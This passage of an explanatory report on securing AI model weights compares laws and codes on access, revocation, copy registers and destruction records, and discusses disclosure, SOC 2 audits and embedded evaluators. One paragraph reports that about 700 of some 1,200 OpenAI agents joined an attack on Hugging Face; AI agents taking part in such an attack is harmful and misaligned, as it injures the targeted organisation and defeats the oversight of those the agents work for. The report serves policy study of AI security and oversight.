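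The table compares how these instruments treat five kinds of record. "Requires" means the text names the record or control. "Expects" means an organisation would need it to meet a broader duty or prove it had done so. "Ignores" means nothing in the instrument depends on it. The last row is based on press accounts of the accord.

| Instrument | Approval | Access | Revocation | Copy location | Destruction |
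|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU trade secret law | Expects | Expects | Expects | Expects, above all for partners' copies | Expects at least a request to return or delete |
| EU code, for signatories | Requires authorisation, though not by two people | Requires a check every six months; ignores logs of each read | Expects | Requires a registry | Expects |
| California's SB 53 | Ignores | Expects | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
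| New York's RAISE Act | Ignores | Expects | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on the audits | Depends on the audits | Depends on the audits | Depends on the audits | Depends on the audits |
| White House accord | Ignores | Expects internal controls of some kind | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

Only the EU code names a list of copies, and none of the six calls for a certificate of destruction. A developer that kept all five kinds of record would go well beyond its legal duties. The best legal reason to keep them is probably that it might one day want to bring a trade secret claim.

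### How much to disclose

Most of these rules let a company describe its own security. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build up the capacity to verify them.

Companies reply that published details would help attackers, and the rules partly allow for this. The EU code lets signatories omit anything that would weaken their security from their public summaries, though the AI Office normally receives the full version. SB 53 allows redactions to protect cybersecurity and trade secrets, but the developer must say what kind of material it has removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

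The companies are right to keep copy registers and decoys secret, and an attacker who knew the exact size of an egress limit would know how slowly to work. Other facts would help a thief very little, and keeping them secret mostly protects the company from embarrassment. A developer could publish how many people can read the weights, whether one person can ever approve access alone, how long it keeps its logs, and how many of the people who left last year still had a working credential when someone tested it. A sound two-person rule still works when outsiders know about it.

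A confidential audit can cover the rest. The auditor sees the register, the logs and the settings under a duty of secrecy, then publishes a conclusion. SOC 2, a common type of security audit, works roughly like this, although the full report usually goes only to customers who agree to keep it private. In a type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a given day. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Only a type 2 report is of much use for weights, because a well-designed procedure for revoking access can still fail in practice when people leave. The company also chooses which systems the audit covers, so a SOC 2 report on a customer-facing service may not cover the research cluster.

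Outside reviews of AI companies, including METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, have so far produced little about weights. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR examined confidential records of OpenAI's agents and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The report is good evidence that outsiders can publish specific and awkward findings without giving attackers instructions. However, METR was investigating a past attack and did not test who could copy a model.

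Regulators could do such testing themselves if they had the staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The call for AI safety that President Emmanuel Macron launched in Paris on 9 November 2026 supports independent assessments and publishing only their non-sensitive results in a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks teeth. The announcement set no timetable or penalties.

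Embedded evaluators would go further than a yearly audit because they would work inside the company and see its systems daily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed his company to the idea. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December, neither arrangement appeared to have produced a public finding about weights.

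An evaluator with that kind of access could run checks that are not possible in a document review. On a day they chose, they could try a former employee's credentials, ask for the register entry of a copy they had found, or see whether an emergency request alerts anyone. They would also become insiders, so the company would have to log and limit their access like everyone else's. Those controls must not give the company a way to shut them out when their findings are unwelcome.
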